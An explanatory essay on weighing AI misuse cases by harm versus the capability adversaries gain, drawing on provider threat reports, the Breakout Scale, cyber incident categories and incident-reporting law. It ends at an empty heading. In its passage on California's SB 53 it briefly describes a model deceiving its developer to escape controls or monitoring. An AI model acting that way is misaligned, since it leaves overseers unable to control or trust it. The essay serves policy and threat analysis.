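# Judging AI misuse by the capability it gives an adversary, not only by the harm done

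## Two questions to ask about a case of AI misuse

Some companies that run AI models publish cases in which they caught people using the models for fraud, propaganda, hacking or other malicious work. Two questions apply to every case: how much harm did it do, and what can the people behind it do now that they could not do before?

The two questions can have very different answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains evidence of a Chinese police influence program with at least hundreds of staff. One of its campaigns, against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, put out YouTube videos that drew at most four views each. The campaign did trivial harm but still matters as a sign of what the organization can do.

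### Who publishes misuse reports

A provider is a company that runs an AI model and can see how its accounts use it. In a misuse report, or threat report, it publishes the malicious uses it found and stopped. Most of the case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report have four headings: the actor, the behavior, the "completions" (what the model produced) and the impact. Harm is covered under impact, but no heading covers what the actor has become able to do, so a reader has to gather the evidence on that from all four.

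OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published such reports since 14 February 2024. In the first, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI had closed the accounts of five groups tied to governments, two to China's and one each to Iran's, North Korea's and Russia's. The groups had mostly looked up public information, translated texts, hunted for coding errors and run basic coding tasks. Three months later, OpenAI published its first report on influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. That report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), led with the finding that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased these operations' audiences. OpenAI did not report influence campaigns that it considered high-impact until October 2026, when it reported one Russian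 and one Iranian campaign, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Google's reports come from its Threat Intelligence Group, whose analysts also track hackers by other means. The group published an analysis in January 2025 and has since turned it into a series, whose conclusions have changed from issue to issue. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 12 February was more reserved, saying that no government-backed hacking group or influence operation had yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities". That assessment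 is no longer the group's latest. The newest *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), of 16 November, describes attackers who increasingly deploy autonomous frameworks in which several AI agents work together.

Providers say they publish to help other companies recognize the same patterns and to inform governments and the public. But they are also writing about their own products, and sometimes about their own interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one Chinese campaign against American data centers and another whose network of accounts spread false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI's interest in both subjects is a reason to be careful with its view of how much the facts in the report matter, though not to doubt the facts themselves.

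### What a provider sees, and what it misses

A provider can see users' accounts, prompts and uploaded files, and the model's answers. These can be surprisingly revealing, because operators also use the model for office paperwork. The people behind the data center campaign, who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, had ChatGPT polish their work reports and uploaded a document on their objectives and strategy. OpenAI could also see how a romance scam it traced to Cambodia was organized, which an outsider could not have learned from the scam's advertisements. The scam used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to track the performance of departments with names like "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team".

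A social media company usually finds an influence operation once its posts are circulating. An AI provider may find it earlier, while someone is still choosing targets and drafting the material, as Anthropic points out in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). But Anthropic also says its visibility into an operation "ends once it's live". After that, the company relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting.

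The provider therefore has to rely on the operators' own claims about much of what happened next. In the Cambodian case, the scammers' inputs suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Internal status reports are not neutral evidence either, because people reporting to a superior have a motive to exaggerate the scale and success of their work.

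Google is better placed than the other two to link a person's use of a model to a later attack. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) draws on activity in Gemini, Google's own model, and on the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for victims. Google can sometimes make that link. It saw one unidentified actor use Gemini to look for particular email accounts and, shortly afterwards, target all of them with fraudulent messages. But as of February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not found the articles and other material that influence operators made with Gemini anywhere outside Gemini.

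A provider also misses whatever never passes through its model. The Chinese police program ran other AI models on its own machines. A Russian operation in Latin America set up a fake research center and hired local people as researchers. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published was the researchers' own work, and that they apparently had no idea their employer was Russian. A provider that looks only at its logs may therefore miss most of an operation's staff, or credit the model with work that people did.

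### Six terms

The rest of the argument depends on keeping six words apart, and a bakery is enough to show the difference.

An incident is a single event, such as a bakery selling a bad batch of pies. Harm is the damage that results, such as customers falling ill. Capability is what someone is able to do, whether or not they do it. A bakery with ovens for 500 loaves a night has that capability even on a night when it bakes 50. Intent is what someone wants to do, even if they lack the means. A baker without a van may want to supply every school in the city.

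Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with AI and what the same actor would achieve without it. If a baker makes 300 loaves by hand and 500 with a mixer, the mixer's uplift is 200 loaves. Organizational capacity is the work a group can keep doing, given its people, procedures, tools and management. A bakery has organizational capacity if it can still open on time when the head baker is ill, because the recipes are written down and someone else can use the ovens.

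Misuse reports often fail to separate the capability AI gives an actor from the harm that results. Anthropic explains uplift as "the AI capability boost", or how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But a boost in capability is not the same as an increase in harm. In one of Anthropic's own cases, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers. AI appears to have greatly increased what the agency could do while adding almost no harm.

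An organization can also have a lot of capacity but get little uplift from a model. The Chinese police program plainly has a lot of capacity, but it used ChatGPT mainly to edit status reports, and it would still have hundreds of staff without it. A case can therefore be good evidence that an organization is formidable without being good evidence that a particular model made it so.

Intent is the easiest of the six to mistake for capability. OpenAI placed the two Chinese campaigns in its June 2026 report in the lowest category of reach, but argued that they mattered because of what they revealed about the operators' intentions. That may be right, but it is a claim about what the operators want. Trying out a story about electricity prices takes only a handful of accounts, so we learn little from the attempt about whether the same people could do anything larger.

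Elsewhere OpenAI has come closer to judging capacity. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), it noted that a campaign built around a fake expert institute had probably reached fairly few people, but singled it out for its "elaborate construction". Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, went further in the company's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, writing that influence operations are usually judged by how widely they spread, but that the Chinese police case "suggests a different metric: institutional capacity".

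### What a model can do and what a group can do

"Capability" has a second ambiguity, which causes more confusion than the first. It can mean what a model can do, or what someone can do with the model. AI companies routinely test a model's capability before release by setting it hard tasks, or by hiring experts to get dangerous help out of it (red teaming), and recording how far it gets. These tests don't measure what a police department, a fraud ring or an advertising agency can do once it has an account.

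OpenAI's first report included both kinds of evidence. In red-team exercises with outside experts, OpenAI had found that GPT-4, its best model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work beyond what people could already do with public, non-AI tools. OpenAI added that the behavior of the five state-linked groups was consistent with that finding. Because the two kinds of evidence agreed in early 2024, there was little reason to dwell on the difference between them.

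The answers to the two questions can differ because the model is only one of the things a group works with. A case from OpenAI's February 2026 report comes close to a controlled experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked ChatGPT for seven short posts in a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. ChatGPT had done the same work for both posts, so the resources the operators already had most likely explain the gap.

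Conversely, a group can become more capable without any change in the model. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The operators used the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines and built systems around them. Some reused files of standing instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, so the people producing the content never had to coordinate or even know of one another. A laboratory test of the model on its own would not detect this added capability.

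The same gap appears when a model refuses to help. ChatGPT declined to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, so it contributed nothing to the plan, but the police appear to have run the campaign anyway. The dispute over misuse reports is about the group's capability, and the model's capability matters as one input to it.

### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Much of the recent evidence on what groups build with AI comes from this one document, which covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It addresses seven areas of harm: hacking, covert influence, spying on people, fraud, the misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another). The people involved range from suspected state hackers and spyware vendors to a lone political activist. The influence section has nine cases, with targets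 on six continents.

Anthropic writes that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it had identified. The cases can therefore show that something happens, but not how often. For example, Anthropic reports that AI directly carried out or coordinated the work in a majority of the cyber operations described. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* correctly repeats this as a statement about the operations in the report. The statement would be wrong about malicious hacking in general, or even about malicious use of Claude, because Anthropic chose the cases partly for being new, and heavy automation is what was new. The sample is also limited to people whom Anthropic caught.

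### Where the two views part

Two people who accept every fact in these reports can still disagree about three things if one ranks cases by the harm done and the other by the capability the adversary gained.

Does AI make the adversary better organized, or does it only increase their output? Anthropic found operators using Claude to write doctrine manuals, employment contracts and rubrics for ranking their own staff, and judged that such work "would otherwise need a staffed program office". A skeptic will want evidence that people follow the manuals, since a model can write one in a minute.

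Does added capacity lead to harm? Most of the influence content that Anthropic discovered drew little or no genuine engagement, and the material reached its widest real audiences where state broadcasters carried it. Someone judging these cases by harm would focus on that limited reach and give little weight to the elaborate systems behind the content. Those systems matter more if the cases are judged by capacity, because an organization that can keep operating can keep trying, and one month's poor results are weak evidence of how it will do the next.

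It is unclear whether anyone can measure capacity from misuse reports. Uplift compares what a group did with AI to what the same group would have done without it, and no one can observe the latter. Providers have only the prompts, the files and what the operators chose to tell their superiors.

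## Judging misuse by the harm it has done

Judging misuse by harm is attractive mainly because harm often leaves traces that outsiders can count, such as stolen records, lost money, and views on a video.

Ranking cases of misuse by the harm they did can be easy, as two cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report show. Hackers whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In Kenya, a single user had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50, and Anthropic concluded that the tweets had failed to reach or influence any real people. The theft plainly did more harm, and two analysts could agree on that even if they disagreed about how skilled these people were or what they might do next year.

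Ranking misuse by harm also helps identify who needs help. The cardholders need new cards. Another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, all of whom need to be warned. For the Kenyan tweets, it is hard to identify any victims who need help.

Judging misuse by harm also helps guard against hype. An Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake X accounts. The company's documents advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", and its dashboards showed engagement in the millions for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify those figures and found no evidence that the content had spread to real communities. Someone judging the platform by harm can wait for evidence of an effect,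 while someone judging it by capability has to decide how much of the company's marketing to believe.

Taking advertised capabilities at face value can do harm. Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), in a collection of advice for people who investigate influence operations, warn that overblown conclusions risk "false alarms, botched policy, and wasted resources". They add that genuine users may lose their posts or accounts if an investigator wrongly attributes what they wrote to an operation. Asking for evidence of harm limits how often anyone acts on such errors, though it does not prevent the errors themselves.

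### The Breakout Scale

The Breakout Scale is the best-known severity measure for influence operations. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published it through the Brookings Institution in 2020 and described it again with more examples in the 2022 collection. OpenAI and Anthropic use it in their misuse reports.

An investigator using the scale asks how many communities an operation's content reaches and how many platforms it appears on. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. Platforms include social media, newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities. Based on the answers, the investigator places the operation in one of six categories, which Nimmo modeled on the system for grading tropical storms.

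A Category One operation stays on one platform and in one community. Examples include a cluster of Twitter bots that only retweet each other and a fiercely partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers. The page stays in this category as long as nobody shares its posts elsewhere, because it reaches only people who already agree with it.

An operation falls into Category Two if it posts on many platforms without spreading beyond its own community, or if it stays on one platform but reaches several communities. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, is an example of the first kind. It posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums but rarely got any response from real users. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, is an example of the second. In October 2019 it stayed on Instagram, where its memes reached supporters of Black Lives Matter, gun rights and LGBTQ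 rights, among others.

Category Three requires content to spread on several platforms, with several communities sharing it on each. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, reached this category in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Venezuela began to pick up its Twitter and YouTube content. Nimmo regards Category Three as a possible tipping point, since journalists may soon notice.

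If mainstream media then report the content uncritically, even without endorsing it, the operation is in Category Four. In 2017, for example, the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets by Internet Research Agency trolls in an article about a backlash against Starbucks. An operation reaches Category Five when a celebrity, who can be a politician, amplifies the content. Nimmo ranks this above a newspaper report because a candidate for office can set off coverage by many outlets at once, and a pop star can reach people who never follow the news. When the British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn unveiled leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online, he moved the operation from its usual Category Two straight to Five.

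A Category Six operation, the highest on the Breakout Scale, has a direct effect on the physical world, legislation, policy or diplomacy, or poses a credible risk of one. An operation called Indian Chronicles qualified when an event it ran led the Pakistani government to summon the Swiss ambassador. For a risk to be credible, the operators must show, in specific detail, both the intent and the apparent ability to cause the effect. Organizing protests by two hostile groups at the same time and place would qualify, but a vague threat would not. The scale therefore considers capability only in this category, and only when the operators have directed it at a particular event.

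The categories are only ranks, so a Four is not twice as bad as a Two, and an average of several ratings would be meaningless. One category may not describe a whole campaign, because Nimmo applies the scale most readily to single moments. In November 2020, a cluster of accounts spread a Spamouflage video that nobody else took up, so that was a Two. Another Spamouflage video reached a Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers.

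A category may reveal little about the people behind an operation. Secondary Infektion jumped from Category Two to Category Five because a party leader decided to use the operation's documents, and the people behind it may have been no more capable afterward.

Anthropic describes Nimmo's scale as measuring "the impact of influence operations", but Nimmo writes only of "potential impact" and says that finding the actual effect on a society would take later analysis of much larger data sets. The reasoning behind the scale is deliberately one-sided. It treats an operation that nobody saw as almost certainly a failure, but does not assume that an operation succeeded because people saw it.

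The scale mainly helps investigators decide what to do next. For an operation rated One or Two, it may be better to keep watching until it is clear who is behind it. A Three is more urgent, but Nimmo suggests first telling the platforms, not the public, because publicity could turn it into a Four. A Five or a Six is likely to merit immediate exposure.

### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic rated eight of its nine influence cases. The Russian state-media case has no rating.

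| Operation | Category | Evidence that Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | 4 | Daily broadcasts on Radio Lengo Songo, amplification on Telegram, pickup by local news outlets |
| Iranian state propaganda institutions | 3 | Several platforms; channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards spread the content |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | 3 | Matching videos on several Bangladesh-focused channels and accounts across social media |
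| UAE-linked operation against the Muslim Brotherhood | 3 | Activity on several social media platforms; no confirmed broad attention or effect on policy |
| Commercial network of about 70 fake news sites | 2 | The network's own sites and matching X accounts; no breakout |
| Malaysian election platform | 2 | Several platforms; no evidence of breakout into real communities |
| Network aligned with the MEK, an Iranian opposition group | 2 | Several platforms, but only the group's own media and amplifier accounts |
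| Political tweets in Kenya | 1 | One platform; only fake accounts and local influencers |
| Russian state-media desks | None | Content published or aired by outlets including Sputnik and RIA Novosti |

By Nimmo's test, some of these Threes look like Twos. Anthropic's stated reason for its rating of the UAE-linked operation is that the activity ran across several platforms. That alone justifies only a Two; otherwise Secondary Infektion, which used 300 sites, would have been a Three. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that carried them. The Iranian rating has better support, although channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards may well count as a single community. If all three were Twos, the Central African operation would be the only one of the eight that had clearly broken out.

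Even that rating takes some judgment. The MEK-aligned network had television, satellite radio and shortwave radio but still got a Two, because the outlets belonged to the group's own political front. Radio Lengo Songo was not independent either. Anthropic cites an investigation by the project All Eyes On Wagner, which found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created and funded the station in 2017. The Four is justified because other local news outlets also carried the material.

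The report is also inconsistent about a fact that could affect a rating. The UAE-linked operator ghostwrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. In its summary of trends, Anthropic refers to ghostwritten testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it says it could not confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. If diplomats did hear it, the operation reached the audience its sponsors wanted, which matters more than how many social media platforms it used.

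Anthropic gives no reason for leaving the Russian state-media case unrated. The scale fits the case badly, because an influence operation breaks out by moving from its own accounts into established media, and these four users were already writing for established media. The results Anthropic could match ranged from a Telegram post with roughly 2,000 views to copy that was read on air, and it could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude. The outlets would have had an audience anyway. The missing rating is still an awkward gap, because Anthropic found that the widest real audiences came through state media.

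So harm can be compared, provided everyone applies the same test. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares the Breakout Scale with other frameworks and finds that they use different names for impact, including "effect" and "effectiveness". A reader comparing one company's rating of Three with another's should look at the evidence behind each rating.

### Grading cyberattacks

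Governments have more practice with cyberattacks, and they tie their grades more closely to a response. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, and the police share a six-level scale that dates from 2018, in which Category 1 is the worst. *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (NCSC, 2023) defines the levels mainly by the victim. An attack on an individual is in Category 6, and one on a small organization is in Category 5. Serious impact on a medium-sized organization is in Category 4, and serious impact on a large organization or local government is in Category 3. Category 2 is for serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large share of the population. Category 1, a national emergency, requires sustained disruption of essential services or damage to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life.

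The category does not depend on the attacker's skill or on whether they used AI. If a teenager and a foreign intelligence service did the same damage to the same hospital, both attacks would get the same category. The category determines who responds, from the local police for a category 6 incident to ministers and a government-wide response for a category 1.

The NCSC counts some harm that has not happened, but rates it as less severe. Serious impact on a large organization is a category 3 incident, "considerable risk" to the same organization is a category 4, and "preliminary indications" of activity against it are a category 5. But an organization must be at risk, so a group that has built a formidable set of tools and not yet chosen a British target fits no category.

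Because the categories stay the same, incident counts can be compared from year to year. In the year to August 2025, the NCSC supported the response to 429 incidents. Of these, 204 were in the top three categories, up from 89 a year earlier, and none was a Category 1 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025, *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents*). No one has a comparable yearly measure of how capable attackers have become.

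In the United States, analysts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) use a formula that covers eight attributes of an incident, under the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* that took effect in April 2017. Three concern the damage: which services failed, what information the victim lost, and how hard it will be to recover. The other five are where in the network the activity took place, what the activity was, what type of actor was behind it, how much other sectors depend on the victim, and the "potential impact".

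Each attribute gets a score and has a fixed weight. As *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains, the result is a weighted average between 0 and 100. If the weights add up to one and each attribute is scored from 0 to 100, then

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈

where w is an attribute's weight and s its score. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the type of actor had a weight of 0.1. Discovering that a foreign state was responsible and not an amateur might raise that attribute from 20 to 100, which would add eight points to the total. So this system does give some credit to who the attacker is, and an intrusion that has done no damage can still score above zero. "Potential impact" is less of a concession than it appears. It is an estimate of what the country would suffer if the victim lost all service, so it describes how important the victim is and not what the attacker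 can do.

The score corresponds to a color, from black for an imminent threat to lives, critical infrastructure or stable government down to white for an "unsubstantiated or inconsequential event". Civilian federal agencies have one hour to report an incident that may have compromised their systems. If an agency finds that an event did not affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information, reporting is voluntary, and CISA may leave the event out of the annual report to Congress. When assessing a campaign, analysts also consider whether incidents are connected and how to combine them. This partly accounts for a persistent attacker, but it works by adding up incidents.

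### Collections of AI incidents

Researchers graded propaganda and hacking long before either involved AI. The nearest equivalents for AI misuse in general are collections of incidents, which list deliberate misuse alongside accidents such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian.

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts events in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. It sets no minimum severity, so a fatal crash and an embarrassing chatbot answer each count as one incident. Its editors group all the public reports about an event, most of them news stories, under one entry. The database omits events that nobody has reported publicly.

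The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human or other legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. A half-built surveillance platform could count as a hazard, so the OECD's definitions leave more room for considering capability than those of any other collection. But the OECD's monitor finds its cases in news reports, which seldom cover a group that is quietly becoming more capable.

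Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has a stricter framework for people who annotate cases one by one. It has four elements: an AI system, someone or something that suffered harm, the harm itself, and a direct link between that harm and the system's behavior. Annotators separate tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a loss of privacy, and they mark whether tangible harm occurred, nearly occurred or could occur. A propaganda video with four views would probably not qualify, because it is hard to say who suffered.

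MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and rate how serious each type of harm was. This makes many very different events comparable, but the ratings can be no better than the news coverage they are based on. When the only coverage is a provider's own misuse report, the rating can't account for anything the provider could not see.

### What the law makes reportable

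Providers publish misuse reports by choice. What the law obliges them to report is much narrower, and nearly all of it is harm.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or border control, to report any "serious incident". This means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), which announced draft guidance on the duty, lists early detection of risks among its aims. But only an incident that has already done harm triggers a report. The draft guidance is also meant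 to align this monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible (European Commission, 2025).

Article 73's duty to report serious incidents probably affects hardly anyone yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the reporting duty may formally exist already, but its force is unclear while the rules for the systems it covers are postponed. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will also receive serious incident reports.

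Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents, and what they are doing about them, to the AI Office. The duty covers companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* notes that the form follows Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act.

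The code's deadlines depend on the type of harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

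A reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause can be enough to start the reporting period. The company then updates its report every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The five-day deadline could plausibly cover a theft like the one by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, but a deadline that covers 70 fake news sites with hardly any readers is much harder to find.

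California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only if a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with making a biological weapon, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. None of Anthropic's influence cases is close to that threshold.

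SB 53 has one reporting trigger that does not require harm. A developer must report when a model deceives it to escape the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is close to a duty to report a dangerous capability, but it covers the model's capabilities, and the law has no equivalent for the capabilities of people using the model. SB 53 and the EU code also require developers to assess dangerous capabilities, again in their models.

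As of December 2026, an actor's growing capacity does not trigger any of these rules. If a provider discovered that a propaganda office had used its model to train staff, write procedures and prepare campaigns in ten languages, but none of this had yet hurt anyone, the rules would not require the provider to tell a regulator. The provider would also decide whether to tell the public. Arms control works differently, because its limits can apply before anyone uses a weapon.

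### What harm scales miss

A harm rating depends partly on how soon someone stops the operation, which has nothing to do with how dangerous its owners are. Anthropic disrupted the network of 70 fake news sites before it had built a real audience, and rated it a Two. It might have become a Four if it had run for another year. In June 2026 Anthropic also banned an account building a surveillance platform, apparently for the commercial intelligence vendor S2T. The work was at a pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets, so there is almost no known harm to rate.

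Defenders of harm scales can reply that the low score is correct, because the harm did not happen and giving points for what might have happened would reintroduce speculation. That is fair, as long as nobody uses the score to decide whether the operators deserve further attention. Nimmo doesn't use it that way. "Persistence has a quality of its own," he writes, and he advises investigators to document operations in detail even when they appear to be failing. Investigators were able to expose Secondary Infektion's part in the British leak because others had recorded its distinctive features while it was still rated a Two. But investigators then have to keep a file on the operators as well as a rating, and people tend to quote the rating rather than the file.

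Harm from surveillance is harder to judge than harm from propaganda because spies try to avoid notice. One operator in China, whose targets matched the priorities of the state's religious affairs apparatus, used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups and Falun Gong practitioners, including weaknesses that could serve as leverage. The people in those dossiers may never find out. There is no system outage or rise in views to measure, and no news story for an incident database to collect.

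One answer is that surveillance is itself a harm. Both the OECD and the EU include violations of rights in their definitions, so the dossiers would count once someone found them. On this view, the problem is detection rather than the scale used to judge harm. This works well enough for dossiers on real people, but less well for a consultant to Mali's security authorities who used Claude to engineer a platform capable of intercepting communications on every mobile network in the country. Claude was helping with software, and if the platform leads to arrests, Anthropic won't see them, and anyone trying to trace them back to that help would need a good deal of luck.

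Some influence operations also don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but has proved less suitable for others. The UAE-linked operator profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. Changing the minds of two or three of them might have been worth more to the sponsors than a million views. The scale allows for this, because an operation that affects policy is rated a Six however few people saw its message. But to give that rating, an investigator would need to show that the message had changed the policy, or at least credibly could.

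Such proof is rare, which weakens the claim that harm is observable. Investigators can usually observe the harm from a theft, but with propaganda they mostly observe reach. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that digital influence can be assessed rigorously only as a change in behavior, compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. By that standard, a view count measures only an intermediate step, and the effect of propaganda is as hard to measure as uplift. People who judge propaganda by harm still have an advantage, mainly because Nimmo's one-sided rule lets them say with some confidence that an unwatched video did very little damage, even though they can't say how much a popular one did.

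The most serious objection is that harm arrives late. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months, because AI lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses at a new scale. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials based the warning on the surge in vulnerabilities that technology companies were discovering. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks that exploited them, so anyone who waited for the incident figures would have had no reason to prepare.

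Yet the agency giving this warning still sorts incidents into six categories by their effect on victims. It uses the categories to decide whom to help now and other evidence to judge future threats. Misuse reports could also separate these two judgments, provided that readers don't treat a Category Two rating as a forecast.

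## Judging misuse by the organization it builds

To judge what the people behind a stopped operation might do next, a reader needs to know what they still have. They may have only some old posts, or an office that can produce new ones every day.

Judging a case by capacity means asking what lasting ability the actor gained from using AI. Sasha Baker of OpenAI suggested "institutional capacity" as a metric, but applying it requires signs that an outsider can check. The most useful signs are the staff a group needs, its routines, and the scale of the programs it keeps running.

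### Staff, routines and standing programs

Staffing substitution means using AI for work that would otherwise need more people. An analyst can look for roles the model fills, such as translator or programmer, languages the group works in though no member speaks them, and skills the group no longer hires for. In one case Anthropic describes, a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria. Claude drafted the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies.

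Before-and-after evidence from a single organization is better, but rare. Anthropic reports that a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit, which once had many teams of analysts, now runs as a single office and produces thousands of investigations a month. An office that does the same work with fewer people saves money but does not necessarily gain capacity. It gains capacity if it puts the money or the people to another use. Anthropic does not give the unit's earlier output, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is growth. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient, but not fundamentally changing whom governments target.

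Routinization turns a one-off task into a written or automated procedure that others can repeat. It leaves behind manuals, templates, reusable instructions, schedules and approval steps. A contractor in China had Claude produce an operating manual and kept it under version control, which records each revision. A manual that someone keeps revising is more likely to be in use than one generated once and saved. Approval steps are also good evidence, because they usually involve more than one person. In the MEK-aligned network, a committee approved content and correctors passed their work up to managers.

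Some signs of routinization are mundane. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to write code for managing their social media accounts, extract usernames, and tidy links for worksheets. These tasks are not attacks in themselves, but people who keep worksheets usually expect to repeat the work.

A standing program has a lasting mission, regular output and continuity between operations. Its scale depends on how much it produces, how many lines of work it runs in parallel, and whether the work continues when people leave. A hacking group that Anthropic traced to China's Hunan province ran separate teams of AI agents for several kinds of work. It saved its target lists and standing instructions between sessions, and thirteen agents collected documents on a schedule, even while the operators were away. The work could therefore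 continue over a night or a weekend, but two of the operators were undergraduates, and nobody knows whether the program would continue after they graduated.

A long project is not necessarily a standing program. One user in China had Claude help write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and took it through many drafts, but the work was due to end when the customer made a decision. Doppelgänger, a Russian network of websites that imitate real news outlets, is a much clearer example of a standing program. According to DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026), it has operated continuously since 2022, and its design favors continuity over short-term visibility.

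A group can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. The fake-news operation in Bangladesh was thoroughly routinized, with scripts that wrote stories in fixed batches and queued videos for publication. But one person ran it, and it would probably end if that person lost interest.

### How a task becomes a department

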